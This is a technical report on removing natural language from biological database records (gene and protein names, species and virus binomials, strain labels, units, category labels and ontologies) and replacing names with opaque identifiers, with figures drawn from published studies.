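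Pericharla and colleagues conclude that the model had to memorise the codes but could use the meaning of the symbols. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of meaning from that of familiarity. Gene symbols appear about 200 times as often as HPO codes in the full-text papers they searched, and none of the three vocabularies combines opaque codes with that much exposure. They also think that frequency matters, and that an identifier acquires its meaning for a model by repeatedly appearing next to the right words. If so, an opaque code could become as informative as TP53 once enough papers had used it. A fairer test would compare common opaque codes with equally common symbols.

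All these models had been trained on enormous amounts of prose. Pericharla and colleagues say that fine-tuning made existing knowledge of the link between symbols and names easier to retrieve, rather than creating the link. So the result doesn't show what a model trained without prose would learn. Such a model would have no phrase "tumor protein p53" to link to TP53. Later training on scientific papers would introduce the phrase, and those papers would mention TP53 far more often than HP:0001337.

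## Protein, organism and strain names

A gene symbol is a few characters long, but the name of the encoded protein is usually a phrase, such as "tyrosine-protein kinase ABL1". Organism names are in Latin, and strain labels often look like codes. A developer stripping natural language from a database will be tempted to keep all of these, because a record without them no longer shows what the protein does or where the sample came from.

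### How proteins get their names

The organisations behind the main sequence and protein databases have agreed on joint rules, NCBI's *International Protein Nomenclature Guidelines*. Under these rules, a good name also fits the matching protein in other species. It should therefore describe what the protein does and avoid mentioning a disease, a body part or the look of a mutant. The guidelines correct names like these:

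| Name to avoid | Recommended name | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ten-eleven translocation-1 | methylcytosine dioxygenase TET1 | refers to chromosomes |
| minichromosome maintenance complex component 7 | DNA replication licensing factor MCM7 | some organisms have no minichromosomes |
| histidine kinase sensor of two component system | two-component system sensor histidine kinase | contains "of" |
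| probable acetylornithine deacetylase | putative acetylornithine deacetylase | "putative" is the only approved word for doubt |
| protein spätzle 5 | protein spatzle 5 | accented letter |

The corrected names in the first two rows still contain the initials of the phrases they replaced. TET1 abbreviates "ten-eleven translocation", and MCM7 abbreviates "minichromosome maintenance".

These rules reduce the number of jokes in the database but increase the amount of English. They list about 100 words that take a hyphen in protein names, from "activated" to "transporting". Several come from human work, such as "recruiting", "harvesting" and "trafficking". A model trained from scratch on sequences with these names could learn a small, regular piece of English, for instance that proteins with "-binding" in their names share certain features. It could not learn what "recruiting" means among people,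 but it would already be able to use the word for proteins if someone later trained it on ordinary text.

Some whimsical gene names also remain. Fruit fly geneticists named one gene after Spätzle, a type of German noodle, and the rule on accents removes only the umlaut. If a protein has no functional name, its whole name can be "protein" followed by the gene symbol, so the whimsical word may be the only distinctive part. If a species has no symbol of its own for a gene, NCBI allows annotators to borrow one from the species where scientists first defined it, so a fly name can appear in mosquito records.

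Like the rules for human gene symbols, the guidelines discourage names containing common words, such as "protein IMPACT", to make searching easier. According to the guidelines, the databases may lack the resources to correct older names.

### Names for proteins nobody understands

When annotators know nothing about a protein's function, they call it a "hypothetical protein" or an "uncharacterized protein". Other names give slightly more information. A "PAS domain-containing protein" has a recognisable segment that occurs in many different proteins. A "flavodoxin family protein" resembles known flavodoxins but may do something else. "Putative" before an activity means that the activity is the most likely one but is still in doubt.

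These words describe the state of human knowledge, so an uncharacterized protein can become a well-characterized one next year without changing. The label indicates whether scientists have studied the protein, which is of little use to a model that is supposed to learn biology.

Placeholder names can mislead even after recoding. A program that replaces each distinct name with a code would give every "uncharacterized protein" in the database the same code, making thousands of unrelated proteins look like one family. It would create a second false family from the entries named "hypothetical protein". The program should treat both names as missing values.

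Consistent codes work better for proteins with real names. Under the guidelines, matching proteins in different species should share a name, so giving each name its own code preserves much of that grouping. Dropping the names altogether may also lose less information than it seems, since software can often predict a protein's name from its sequence.

### What a species name records

A species has a two-word Latin name, or *binomial*. The first word is the genus, and the second, the epithet, identifies the species within that genus. *Escherichia coli* combines the surname of the doctor Theodor Escherich with the Latin for "of the colon".

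Early species names were descriptions. In 1738 the English whiting, now *Merlangius merlangus*, had a name of 14 Latin words describing its fins, mouth and proportions. Heard and Mlynarek (2023), in *Naming the menagerie*, credit Linnaeus, the Swedish botanist who popularised two-word names (binomials), with separating the naming of a species from its description. Once a name no longer had to describe the species, the namer could use the second word, the epithet, to record anything. The modern rules for animals require at least two letters from the Roman alphabet, and the word can come from any language or none.

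Several studies have counted what namers chose. Heard and Mlynarek combine four of them, and De Grave, Cole and van der Meij (2025), in *Decoding the bare necessities of decapod crustacean nomenclature through the ages*, add crabs, shrimps and their relatives. The figures are percentages of names:

| Group | Names | Appearance | Place | Habitat or host | Person | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
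| *Aloe* plants | 915 | 39 | 20 | 4 | 30 | 7 |
| Parasitic worms named 2000–2020 | 2,891 | 21 | 19 | 21 | 35 | 4 |
| Spiders | 47,325 | 41 | 27 | 6 | 19 | 7 |
| Plant-feeding insects and mites | 2,739 | 33 | 11 | 27 | 15 | 14 |
| Crabs, shrimps and relatives | 22,363 | 43 | 19 | in "other" | 24 | 14 |

The last row is partly guesswork because older papers rarely explain the names they introduce. De Grave and colleagues inferred about 54% of the origins from the words themselves. When they checked 200 names against the original papers, 90% matched and the rest could not be confirmed or ruled out.

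Joke names are less common than their fame suggests. Examples include the tiny frog *Mini mum* and the coral-dwelling crab *Lithoscaptus doughnut*, but popular culture accounts for only 0.12% of the names in the crab and shrimp study.

Names that record a place, habitat or host matter most for stripping, because they can repeat a field that the program has removed. *Eurosta solidaginis* is a fly that makes galls on goldenrod, whose Latin name is *Solidago*, so deleting /host from its record leaves the host in /organism. Similarly, 81 of the crab and shrimp names use *japonica* or *japonicus*, which point to Japan even if the record has no location.

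A reader can't always tell what an epithet means from its spelling. The crab *Sesarma calypso* is probably named after a Greek nymph, and the shrimp *Synalpheus calypso* is named after Jacques Cousteau's ship. A model that has never read prose would have to infer any meaning from the other fields, for instance by noticing that *japonica* tends to appear with Japanese coordinates.

### Who is honoured

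Honorific names commemorate people, mostly scientists. Among the parasitic worms, about four fifths of the honorific names are for researchers, collectors or people who gave technical help. Up to 140 of roughly 1,000 are for partners and relatives, and 13 are for celebrities. Researchers who are famous in their field can receive dozens of names. De Grave and colleagues found 85 for the crustacean specialist Lipke Holthuis and 76 for another, Alain Crosnier. A few names are sold. A Bolivian monkey is called *Callicebus aureipalatii*, "of the golden palace", because the online casino GoldenPalace.com gave $650,000 to conservation.

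Few of the people honoured are women. Heard and Mlynarek cite figures of 6% for the plants of New Caledonia, 13% for *Aloe* (nearly half of them partners or relatives of the namers) and 19% for birds named between 1950 and 2019. They also report that 96% of the bird species named since 1950 live in the Global South, but 68% of the people honoured came from the Global North.

Women are 11.7% of the scientists honoured in the names of crab and shrimp species since 1758, and 16.9% of those honoured since 1958. De Grave and colleagues attribute this to the small number of women in the field and find almost no bias in the naming itself. They note that 11% of the women honoured since 1958 have more than two species named after them, compared with 13% of the men. But this comparison includes only people who already have a species named after them, so it can't detect bias in who gets a first one.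 The better evidence is that women make up 17% to 28% of taxonomists, depending on the sample, so 16.9% is just below the range.

Following Latin grammar, a species epithet honouring a man usually ends in *-i* and one honouring a woman in *-ae*, so the spelling often shows the person's sex. There are exceptions, such as *Porcellana gordoni*, named for Isabella Gordon. A list of species names is therefore a faint record of who had status in science, although it contains nothing about how these people thought.

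The names may also change. According to *Call me by your name*, an article on the naming of fungi, most critics of offensive or colonial names want to amend the naming rules. A program that assigns codes by the spelling of /organism would treat a renamed species as a new one, so it should use the taxonomy number instead.

Deleting a name doesn't undo its effect on what scientists chose to measure. Heard and Mlynarek describe a study of plant-feeding insects and mites that may be splitting into separate species on different host plants. Researchers were more than twice as likely to test a species for this if its name referred to its host. The names predated the tests, often by a century or more. The name may not be the whole cause, since a species that keeps to one plant is a natural candidate for both the name and the test. If the name is part of the cause, genetic databases hold extra data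 on these species because of it, and deleting the name leaves those data in place.

### Virus names

Virus species used to have names in plain English, such as *West Nile virus*. In 2021 the International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses decided that every species should have a binomial. The West Nile species is now *Orthoflavivirus nilense*, and the species that includes the virus that causes COVID-19 is *Betacoronavirus pandemicum*. The viruses themselves keep their everyday names, so databases need both.

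The committee had thousands of species to rename. *Guidance for creating individual and batch latinized binomial virus species names* explains how to do it one at a time or in bulk. To honour a person or an organisation, the namer gives the name a Latin ending and then puts it in the genitive, the case that means "of". The examples use an imaginary genus:

| Named after | Latin form | Species name |
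| --- | --- | --- |
| Jane Goodall | Goodalla | *Examplovirus goodallae* |
| Max Delbrück | Delbruckus | *Examplovirus delbrucki* |
| UNICEF | unicefum | *Examplovirus unicefi* |

The reform makes virus names look less like language without removing much of it. An English dictionary check would flag "West Nile virus" but miss *nilense*, which still refers to the Nile. *Pandemicum* is arguably worse than the old name, which described an illness, because it records what the virus did to human society.

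### Latin names made by computer

Most microbes have never grown in a laboratory, and scientists know them only from DNA in soil, seawater or the gut. Sequencing finds new species far faster than scientists can name them, so the Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB), which classifies bacteria and archaea by their genomes, gives many of them placeholder codes made of letters and digits.

People find such codes hard to remember, so some microbiologists generate names in bulk. One method combines Latin and Greek roots into descriptive names, such as one meaning "bird gut rod". With 100 choices for each of three parts, a program can make a million such names. In 2022 the microbiologist Mark Pallen and colleagues published more than 65,000 arbitrary names for unnamed groups in GTDB. These follow the spelling and grammar of Latin but don't describe anything.

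An arbitrary Latin name is in effect an opaque identifier that people can pronounce. If two microbes with such names had exchanged them before publication, nobody would have lost any information. But *Eurosta solidaginis* is named after goldenrod, its host plant. If it had exchanged names with a fly named after the thistles it lives on, both names would have been misleading.

A filter that looks for language would mistakenly flag the arbitrary, generated names because they look like Latin, and miss strain labels full of human information because they look like codes. A developer may as well recode the generated names along with the rest, since this takes no extra work and the names, like any other code, will gain meaning as papers use them.

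### Strains, isolates and cell lines

A *strain* is a distinct genetic line within a species, an *isolate* is a sample from one particular source, and a *cell line* is a population of cells that laboratories keep growing. Their labels have few rules. The ones below are all examples from INSDC's schema:

| Label | Field | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient #152 | /isolate | a patient's number |
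| Sprague-Dawley | /strain | two surnames, those of a rat breeder and his wife |
| Escherichia coli strain DH5 alpha | /lab_host | the initials of Douglas Hanahan, who developed the strain |
| MCF7 | /cell_line | the initials of the Michigan Cancer Foundation |
| Homo sapiens HeLa cells | /lab_host | the start of a patient's name, Henrietta Lacks |
| CGC:CB3912 | /bio_material | a stock centre and the prefix of a laboratory in Cambridge |
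| ATCC:26370 | /culture_collection | a culture collection and a serial number |

"Patient #152" is recognisably language, but MCF7 and DH5 alpha look like arbitrary codes. Only someone who knows the history of these names can tell that they aren't arbitrary. Checking their characters would not distinguish them from true serial numbers.

The culture-collection number contains the least natural language of these labels. INSDC takes the institution code from a fixed list, here ATCC for the American Type Culture Collection, and the institution assigns the rest. The digits don't indicate the organism, place or collector, but anyone can look them up, as with a UniProt accession number, and the catalogue entry will usually give the species and where the strain came from.

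One culture can also have several numbers. INSDC shows a record with both ATCC:11775 and CECT:515, from an American and a Spanish collection. A program that recoded each number separately would turn one strain into two. Microbes in personal or laboratory collections don't get such numbers, because the schema puts them under /strain, where submitters can write anything.

Influenza labels are especially compact. For example, A/duck/Alberta/35/76 means type A, from a duck, in Alberta, sample 35, in 1976. Virologists leave out the host if it was human. Modeling how influenza evolves requires the year, and probably the host and place. Because the format is fixed, a program can split the label at the slashes, keep the year as a number and recode the rest.

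For other strains, the usual approach is to replace the labels with one consistent code per strain. Dropping the labels would merge harmless laboratory *E. coli* with the strains that cause food poisoning. A code keeps them separate and loses only the history reflected in the label's spelling. The developer should first check whether the label contains a date or place that appears nowhere else in the record.

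### Why organism identity is hard to drop

The same DNA can encode different proteins in different organisms. In the standard genetic code, the triplets TAA, TAG and TGA all end a protein. In mycoplasmas, a group of very small bacteria, only TAA and TAG do. In many ciliates, which are single-celled pond creatures, only TGA does. A TAA in the middle of a human gene would cut the protein short, but in one of these ciliates it adds an amino acid.

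A model can sometimes infer the organism from the DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe Evo 2, a model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They inserted stop triplets into the genes of five species and measured the probability the model assigned to the result. Evo 2 distinguished the three genetic codes these species use, but for ciliates it needed 4,000 to 8,000 letters of context around the change.

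A long stretch of genome is thus enough to identify the species, so deleting the species name removes little information and does little to hide the organism's identity. Many GenBank records are much shorter than 4,000 letters, and for those the name, or a code for it, matters more. A developer could record which genetic code an organism uses without naming the organism, since the schema has a numbered list of genetic codes. But organisms also differ in which synonymous triplets they prefer and in how they switch genes on, and no single number captures all these differences.

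### Lineage labels in Evo 2

Evo 2's developers gave the model some organism names by writing them into the DNA. The label for *E. coli* gives its full classification:

| Rank | Text in the label |
| --- | --- |
| Domain | BACTERIA |
| Phylum | PSEUDOMONADOTA |
| Class | GAMMAPROTEOBACTERIA |
| Order | ENTEROBACTERALES |
| Family | ENTEROBACTERIACEAE |
| Genus | ESCHERICHIA |
| Species | ESCHERICHIA |

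In the sequence, each name follows a letter for its rank, semicolons separate the ranks, and a vertical bar marks each end. The whole label is 126 characters long. Evo 2 reads one character at a time, so the A, C and T in BACTERIA are the same symbols as the letters of DNA. The last row seems to be a mistake, because the species slot repeats the genus, so the label as printed doesn't distinguish *E. coli* from its closest relatives. NVIDIA's *Evo 2 Protein Structure Overview* (2025) gives the same text.

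The labels appear only in the later part of training, when the developers lengthened the stretches of DNA the model could process at once. For the larger version of Evo 2, this part covered 600 billion of the 9.3 trillion letters, or about 6%. The developers put a label every 131,000 letters in genomes from GTDB, or about 35 in the *E. coli* genome, and one at the start of each sequence from a virus database. They describe no labels for animals, plants or fungi. They excluded the labels from the training score, so the model learned to use the names as context but was not trained to write them.

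The label was meant to *condition* the model, that is, to influence which DNA it predicts next. According to NVIDIA, a user can put a label anywhere in the input to push the output towards a chosen organism. Arc Institute's *Evo Designer*, a web tool for the model, offers this as a "species prompt". *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* describes a similar practice beyond Evo 2, in which a model is given special symbols for a target species and a desired level of gene activity so that it writes DNA suited to both.

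Evo 2 is probably the best existing example of what a model trained on stripped records would look like, though its developers weren't trying to avoid human models. Its training data were almost pure DNA, and the remaining language consisted of lineage names, including Escherichia, which comes from the surname of Theodor Escherich. As with gene symbols, the main concern is that these names would link the model to the literature if someone later trained it on text.

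The labels would probably work just as well if they were numbers. A model that has never read prose can't know that "entero" refers to the gut, so it has to learn what each label means from the DNA that follows. Each taxonomic rank would need its own number, so that two species in one family still share the first five. Otherwise the model would have to rediscover which organisms are related, and it would learn almost nothing from the label of a rare species. Users would also need a table to convert "*Escherichia*" to its number.

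The developer should keep the names until the data selection is finished, whatever replaces them afterwards. Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 without viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), so that the public model wouldn't help anyone design a human virus. The exclusion appears to have worked, since Evo 2's scores showed no correlation with laboratory measurements of mutated proteins from human viruses. If every organism name and taxonomy number had already been removed, the developer would have had to identify those viruses from their sequences alone.

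## Units, category labels and closed vocabularies

Once a program has dropped the free text and recoded the names, most of the words left in a record are units, such as "microlitres", and labels that somebody picked from a list, such as "female" or "genomic DNA". A program can turn both into numbers. This works almost perfectly for units, but the numbers that replace labels still reflect the human decisions behind those labels.

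### Units as numbers

Deleting the units would make the measurements impossible to interpret. A temperature of 30 is warm in degrees Celsius, just below freezing in Fahrenheit and far colder than liquid nitrogen in kelvin. Porter, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Using a units ontology to annotate pre-existing metadata*, recall the Mars Climate Orbiter, which burned up in the Martian atmosphere because one team planned in metric units and another in English ones.

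But a unit doesn't have to be a word. Schadow and McDonald (2024), in *The Unified Code for Units of Measure*, set out a code, UCUM, that computers can exchange without ambiguity. Older codes had clashes such as "cd", which could mean a candela (a unit of light) or a hundredth of a day. In UCUM, most units are a number multiplied by powers of seven base units: the metre, second, gram, radian, kelvin, coulomb and candela. This table applies the method to some familiar units:

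| Unit | Origin of the name | Value in base units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| newton (force) | Isaac Newton | 1,000 g·m/s² |
| hertz (frequency) | Heinrich Hertz | 1/s |
| becquerel (radioactivity) | Henri Becquerel | 1/s |
| gray (radiation dose) | Louis Harold Gray | 1 m²/s² |
| sievert (radiation dose, weighted for harm) | Rolf Sievert | 1 m²/s² |
| international foot (length) | part of the body | 0.3048 m |
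| barn (area) | farm building | 10⁻²⁸ m² |

The last column gives the best argument that units aren't natural language. Renaming the newton wouldn't change any measurement, and a reader who knows no English can do the same calculations. Schadow and McDonald describe units as mathematically defined symbols, not abbreviations of words.

The history of the names is the best argument on the other side. In December 1942, two physicists at Purdue University wanted a name for 10⁻²⁴ cm², a convenient unit for the size of the target an atomic nucleus presents to a passing particle. *Note on the Origin of the Term "barn"* (Holloway and Baker, 1947) describes how they considered their colleagues' names over dinner in the cafeteria. "Oppenheimer" and "Manley" were too long, and people might confuse "Bethe" with the Greek letter. Manley's first name, "John", already had another use, but it led one of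 them, who came from the country, to think of "barn", which suited an area that is large by nuclear standards. ORAU's *Why Did They Call It That?* adds that physicists later used a much smaller unit called the shed.

Older units have similar histories. People based the foot on the body and some measures of land on the area one could plough in a morning. According to Schadow and McDonald, even which units count as metric, and so can take a prefix like "kilo", is a cultural matter that changes over time, as language does.

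Units are unusually easy to clean because only their names are language, so a program can delete the name and keep what it stands for.

### Converting the units

The program converts all values of each quantity to one unit and drops the unit's name from the records. It multiplies lengths in feet by 0.3048 to get metres, and adds 273.15 to temperatures in degrees Celsius to get kelvin. The unit then needs to appear only once, in the schema.

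Converting a measurement to a standard unit can still reveal its original unit. A height of 6 feet becomes 1.8288 m, and hardly anyone measures a person's height to a tenth of a millimetre. Rounding to the precision of the original measurement mostly fixes this.

Reducing every unit to its base units and keeping nothing else would be a worse mistake. Hertz would become indistinguishable from becquerels, and grays from sieverts, though 1 gray of alpha radiation counts as 20 sieverts. The program needs the kind of quantity as well as the unit, so QUDT, the catalogue of units that Porter and colleagues used, lists kinds of quantity separately.

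UCUM also lets people add free-text remarks in curly braces, as in "%{vol}" for percent by volume. Programs that fully follow the standard must ignore these remarks. Schadow and McDonald allowed them reluctantly, because people "deeply believe that they need annotations". Health Intersections' *Extending UCUM?* (2025), a post by a programmer who has written two UCUM libraries, points out that one person may write {tabs} where another writes {tablets}, and that nobody controls the wording or translates it. Conversion therefore removes the remarks automatically, but this also removes some scientific information. Without the remark, a model can't tell 40% alcohol by volume from 40% by weight.

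In practice, the hardest part is recognising the unit. Porter and colleagues collected 355,057 uses of units from ecological databases and found 7,110 different spellings, including "g/m2", "gm-2" and "gramPerMeterSquared". Their program used several hundred text substitutions to match spellings to QUDT codes. It matched only 896 spellings, but those accounted for 91% of all uses. When 24 data managers checked the results for their own sites, they found one possible error. Many of the rare spellings were place names, labels and other misplaced text. A developer who keeps only the values with a recognised unit would remove that text too, but would lose about 9% of the measurements.

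Submitters also put units in field names. BioSample is NCBI's database of the biological samples used in experiments, and the European Bioinformatics Institute runs a similar one called BioSamples. In *The variable quality of metadata about biological samples used in biomedical experiments*, Gonçalves and Musen (2019) found field names such as "Altitude (m)", "weight_kg" and "Weight..kg" in these databases. A program that replaces field names with numbers has to extract the unit first.

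### Units that depend on the body

For a few units, the human element is in the number as well as the name. The candela and related units such as the lumen measure light by how bright it looks to an average human eye. One watt of green light can be 683 lumens, while one watt of infrared is zero. Converting lumens to another unit of brightness keeps this weighting, and recovering the watts requires the light's spectrum. The sievert similarly weights radiation by the harm it does to human tissue.

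Medicine has many more such units. FHIR's *ValueSet ehdsi ucum unit*, a list of unit codes for health records, includes {ARU}, the aspirin response unit, and [AU], the allergy unit. UCUM programs ignore the first because it is in curly braces. They treat units of the second kind as *arbitrary*, meaning that they are defined only by the test procedure and no other unit converts to them. For these, the program should keep the value and replace the unit with a code, as it would for a category.

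A model can't learn what people believe or want from any of this, so it matters little to Kumar and Garrabrant's argument. A pain score from 0 to 10 matters more because it is a patient's report of a feeling. The score has no unit to remove, and removing the report would require dropping the field.

### What a category label carries

Recoding category labels removes only their spelling. The codes preserve the number of options on the list and the way those options divide up the things being classified.

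The number of options limits how much information a value can hold. A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits:

| List | Options | Most a value can carry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of DNA replication (GenBank) | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Dominant hand (BioSample) | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Sex (BioSample) | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Division (GenBank) | 18 | 4.2 bits |
| Human Phenotype Ontology | 18,800 | 14.2 bits |
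| Gene Ontology | 43,303 | 15.4 bits |

A value carries less information when some options are more common than others than when all are equally common. In a two-option sex column where 90% of the values are "female", each value carries 0.47 bits on average instead of 1. For comparison, INSDC allows 95 characters in free text, so a 14-character note like "non-cyanogenic" could carry up to 92 bits.

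The best reason to treat closed lists as data is that a submitter who can only choose between three options has no room for an opinion or their own wording. But this only limits the information in each value, so the total grows with the number of records, unlike the total for a list of gene symbols. A three-option field can hold about 200 kilobytes of information across a million records.

The limit on bits per value also doesn't depend on subject matter. The options for DNA replication are left, right and both, and the options for a person's dominant hand are left, right and ambidextrous. After recoding, both fields contain 0, 1 and 2, and both carry at most 1.6 bits per value.

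### Recoding sex and diagnosis

Consider an invented study of 200 people, with one column for sex and one for whether a psychiatrist diagnosed depression:

| Original labels | After recoding | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| female, depression | 0, 1 | 30 |
| female, no depression | 0, 0 | 70 |
| male, depression | 1, 1 | 15 |
| male, no depression | 1, 0 | 85 |

The words are gone, but the second column is still 1 for 30% of group 0 and 15% of group 1. The mutual information between the columns is 0.024 bits with or without the words, and swapping the 0s and 1s would not change it.

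Suppose the records also show how active each gene is. A model will quickly learn that people in group 1 have active Y-chromosome genes, so the sex column mostly repeats information already in the measurements. But a psychiatrist decided each value in the diagnosis column by talking to someone, and no pattern of gene activity comes close to reproducing those decisions. A model that learns to predict this column is learning a little about how psychiatrists judge people, even though the word "depression" never appears in its training data.

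Lists also divide the same attribute differently. BioSample's ten options for sex include neuter, hermaphrodite and "pooled male and female", and four of them (not determined, missing, not applicable and not collected) describe the state of the record. According to *Analyzing sex imbalance in EGA and dbGaP biological databases*, the European archive EGA has only male, female, unknown and null. Anyone who reduces either list to 0 and 1 has to decide what to do with the other options, which adds another human choice to the data.

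To remove the categories themselves, a developer has to drop the column or replace it with a measurement. A count of Y-chromosome DNA could replace the sex column for most human samples, but no comparable measurement exists for a psychiatric diagnosis.

### Ontologies and behaviour

The largest closed vocabularies are *ontologies*, which define their terms and arrange them in hierarchies. The Gene Ontology and the Human Phenotype Ontology already give each term an opaque code, so a program can remove the wording by keeping only the codes. But the codes still group genes and diseases under human concepts. Most of these concepts are biochemical or anatomical, but the Gene Ontology also has terms for memory, cognition, and aggressive, maternal and social behavior. The Human Phenotype Ontology has terms for anxiety, depression and autistic behavior.

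A model trained on the codes could learn which genes go with "social behavior" without learning what social behavior is. The amount of information is small. Pericharla and colleagues report more than 200,000 links between diseases and signs in the Human Phenotype Ontology. Recording which sign appears in each of 200,000 links takes at most 355 kilobytes, at 14.2 bits per link, and only a fraction of the links concern behavior. Still, if someone later supplies the terms, the codes make it easy to connect the data to human psychology.

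A developer can remove this material more cleanly than most other material by dropping the branches of the hierarchy under terms such as "behavior" and "cognition". Once a person has chosen the branches, a program can remove them using the codes alone. The choice isn't obvious in borderline cases, since a gene that affects sleep or feeding may be as useful to a biologist as one that affects digestion.

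### Whether a list of words is a language

*A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) covers 100 restricted versions of English. It defines a *controlled natural language* as one deliberately constructed from a single natural language. Such a language restricts the words, grammar or meanings, but speakers of the original can still understand it without much training.

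Basic English, from 1930, has only 850 root words, including 18 verbs, yet people have written novels and textbooks in it. Choosing one of its 850 words conveys at most 9.7 bits, less than choosing a Gene Ontology term. The Gene Ontology has about 50 times as many terms, but nobody could write a novel with them because they don't combine into sentences. A short word list therefore doesn't keep language out if people can combine the words freely. Kuhn excludes controlled vocabularies from the definition of controlled natural language because they have no grammar.

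A whole record is a harder case, because the schema works a little like a grammar, with field names as verbs and values as nouns. INSDC's manual shows how to read an entry aloud as an English sentence. An entry with the key CDS, the position 23..400, the product "alcohol dehydrogenase" and the gene "adhI" becomes a sentence about a coding sequence that starts at base 23, ends at base 400 and has that product and gene.

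Kuhn's classification helps here because it is graded. It rates languages from 1 to 5 for precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity, with English at one end of each scale and propositional logic at the other. The scale for naturalness is the relevant one:

| Class | What it looks like to a speaker of the original language |
| --- | --- |
| N1 | mostly symbols, with words only as optional names |
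| N2 | words are essential, but symbols or odd structure dominate, and speakers typically can't follow it by intuition |
| N3 | not quite proper sentences, but largely understandable |
| N4 | proper sentences that make clumsy texts |
| N5 | natural sentences and natural texts |

Kuhn counts only N3 and above as controlled natural languages. An ordinary GenBank entry would probably be N2, since the words matter but a newcomer couldn't follow it. Recoding its names, labels and field names would lower it to N1. Recoding therefore makes a record less like language on this scale, though the record wasn't very close to begin with.

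The classes are not sharply defined. Kuhn calls their number somewhat arbitrary, and *Lexpresso* (2014) tentatively rates its own controlled language between N4 and N5. A more serious limitation for this report is that the scale measures how readable a text is, not how much it reveals about people. A set of logical formulas about jealousy could be N1, and so could the recoded depression column.

### Closed fields that people fill with text

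The log₂ *k* limit holds only if people choose from the list, and often they don't. Gonçalves and Musen checked 6.6 million BioSample records from June 2017 against NCBI's own rules for each field. The last column here comes from their counts:

| What the field should contain | Values checked | Valid | Number not valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| an option from a fixed list | 4,165,320 | 92% | 322,587 |
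| a date or time | nearly 1 million | 74% | about 260,000 |
| a whole number | 163,535 | 74% | 42,834 |
| a term from an ontology | 1,976,642 | 32% | 1,337,488 |
| true or false | 7,585 | 27% | 5,570 |

The field for sex contained "makle", "castrated horse" and "Department I of Internal Medicine". Many of the errors are harmless variations, such as "Yes" in place of "true". Some answers don't fit because the allowed values are too crude. For example, someone entered "ex-smoker" in a field that allows only true or false.

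The numeric fields are more worrying, because a program that relied on the schema would keep their values without checking them for text. The field for a host's taxonomy number sometimes contained the species name *Mus musculus*, which a developer should be able to remove because the number replaces it. The field for a medication code should hold a whole number but never did, and its values included drug names such as "Simvastatin".

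BioSample offers stricter sets of fields for particular kinds of sample, but 85% of records used a generic set with no requirements. Records that used a specific set were less accurate in most groups of fields than those that used the generic one.

More recent figures are no better. In *Extraction of biological terms using large language models*, Ikeda, Zou and colleagues (2025) looked at human samples that had a disease field in November 2024. NCBI's rules require the field to match a label in the Disease Ontology, but only 148,876 of 595,177 (25%) did. This isn't directly comparable with the 32% above, which covers nine fields and also accepts synonyms. BioSample had 18,650 different field names in 2017 and 76,282 by June 2024, and three quarters of the latter appeared in only one project. Submitters had entered one common cell line, HEK293T, under 27 field names, including "strain" and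 "tissue".

Ikeda and colleagues also found data where text should be. One description contained a coronavirus sequence of about 30,000 letters, which a program that drops descriptions would delete. One field's name was a short string of DNA letters, which a program that copies field names would treat as a label.

Databases can get more complete records by making fields mandatory. INSDC did this in 2023 for the place and date of collection of new samples. *The European Nucleotide Archive in 2024* reports that, from the four months before the change to the four months after, the share of samples with a country rose from 70% to 92%, and the share with a date from 52% to 91%. *DDBJ update in 2025* reports a similar rise for countries at the Japanese database. These figures measure only whether people filled in the fields, not whether the values were correct. Even a value from the permitted list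 can be false. *What is the real value of omics data?* describes samples of HEK293, a cell line from a female, with the label "male".

A developer can keep language out without the submitters' cooperation by having the program compare each value with the list, keep it if it matches and otherwise mark it as missing. This enforces the log₂ *k* limit whatever people typed. In the 2017 data, it would discard 8% of the values in fields with fixed lists and 68% of those in fields for ontology terms. Simple repairs would recover some of them, such as replacing the underscores in "lung_squamous_carcinoma" with spaces.

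Language models can recover more. In *Use of a Structured Knowledge Base Enhances Metadata Curation* (2024), a language model alone raised the share of BioSample field names that followed the official dictionary from 70% to 77%. With a template listing the correct fields, the share reached 100%. In *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (2026), Hardi, O'Connor and colleagues gave a model access to the ontologies and tested it on 839 records that an expert had corrected. In fields that require an ontology term, 92% of its values matched the expert's, compared with 36% for a model without that access.

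Like cleaning the notes, this kind of repair goes beyond field-level stripping. About one in twelve repaired ontology values didn't match the expert's, and such errors are as hard to spot as a language model's wrong guess at a chemical structure. But they mostly affect the accuracy of the scientific data. If the program rejects any answer that isn't on a list of *k* allowed terms, the submitter's wording cannot get through, and even a bad repair carries at most log₂ *k* bits.

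## Replacing names with opaque identifiers

A table of gene activity needs a label on every row, so a developer who removes the gene names has to replace them with codes. A program can do this quickly, but one missed synonym or leftover database number can reveal which gene a code stands for.

### The procedure

In a data file from the Saccharomyces Genome Database (2024), or SGD, the yeast gene TFC3 also has the names FUN24, TSV115, tau 138 and YAL001C. To replace them, a program:

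1. collects every name and synonym from a public database;
2. resolves them to one entity, here SGD's entry S000000001;
3. draws a random code, such as G4071;
4. writes the code wherever one of the names occurs, including in column headings and labels;
5. deletes every other identifier that leads back to the gene;
6. moves the table of names and codes, called the *key*, somewhere safe or destroys it.

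The first two steps are harder than they look because old names persist. SGD changed the gene name ADE5,7 to ADE57 but kept the old name as an alias, according to the *SGD Newsletter, Fall 2021* (2021). A program that splits lists at commas would split the old name into "ADE5" and "7" and recognise neither.

Several genes can also share a symbol. *scTrilemma* (2026), a model of single-cell data, therefore refers to genes by their identifiers in Ensembl, a genome database. It first removes version endings such as ".1", since otherwise two versions of one identifier would look like two genes.

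In the fourth step, the program should replace long names before short ones. If it replaces "TFC3" first, most of the description in "transcription factor TFIIIC subunit TFC3" will remain next to the code. The program also needs a list of exceptions. When Zhang and Li replaced gene names in single-cell files, they replaced the gene name in cell labels such as "CD14+ monocytes" but left CTRL and RPE alone. Both are gene symbols, but in those files CTRL meant "control" and RPE referred to a layer of the retina.

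Measurements should keep their values. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, describe a question about the euro rising from $1.36 to $1.40. A model answered it correctly, but after their software replaced both amounts with codes, the model concluded that the euro had fallen.

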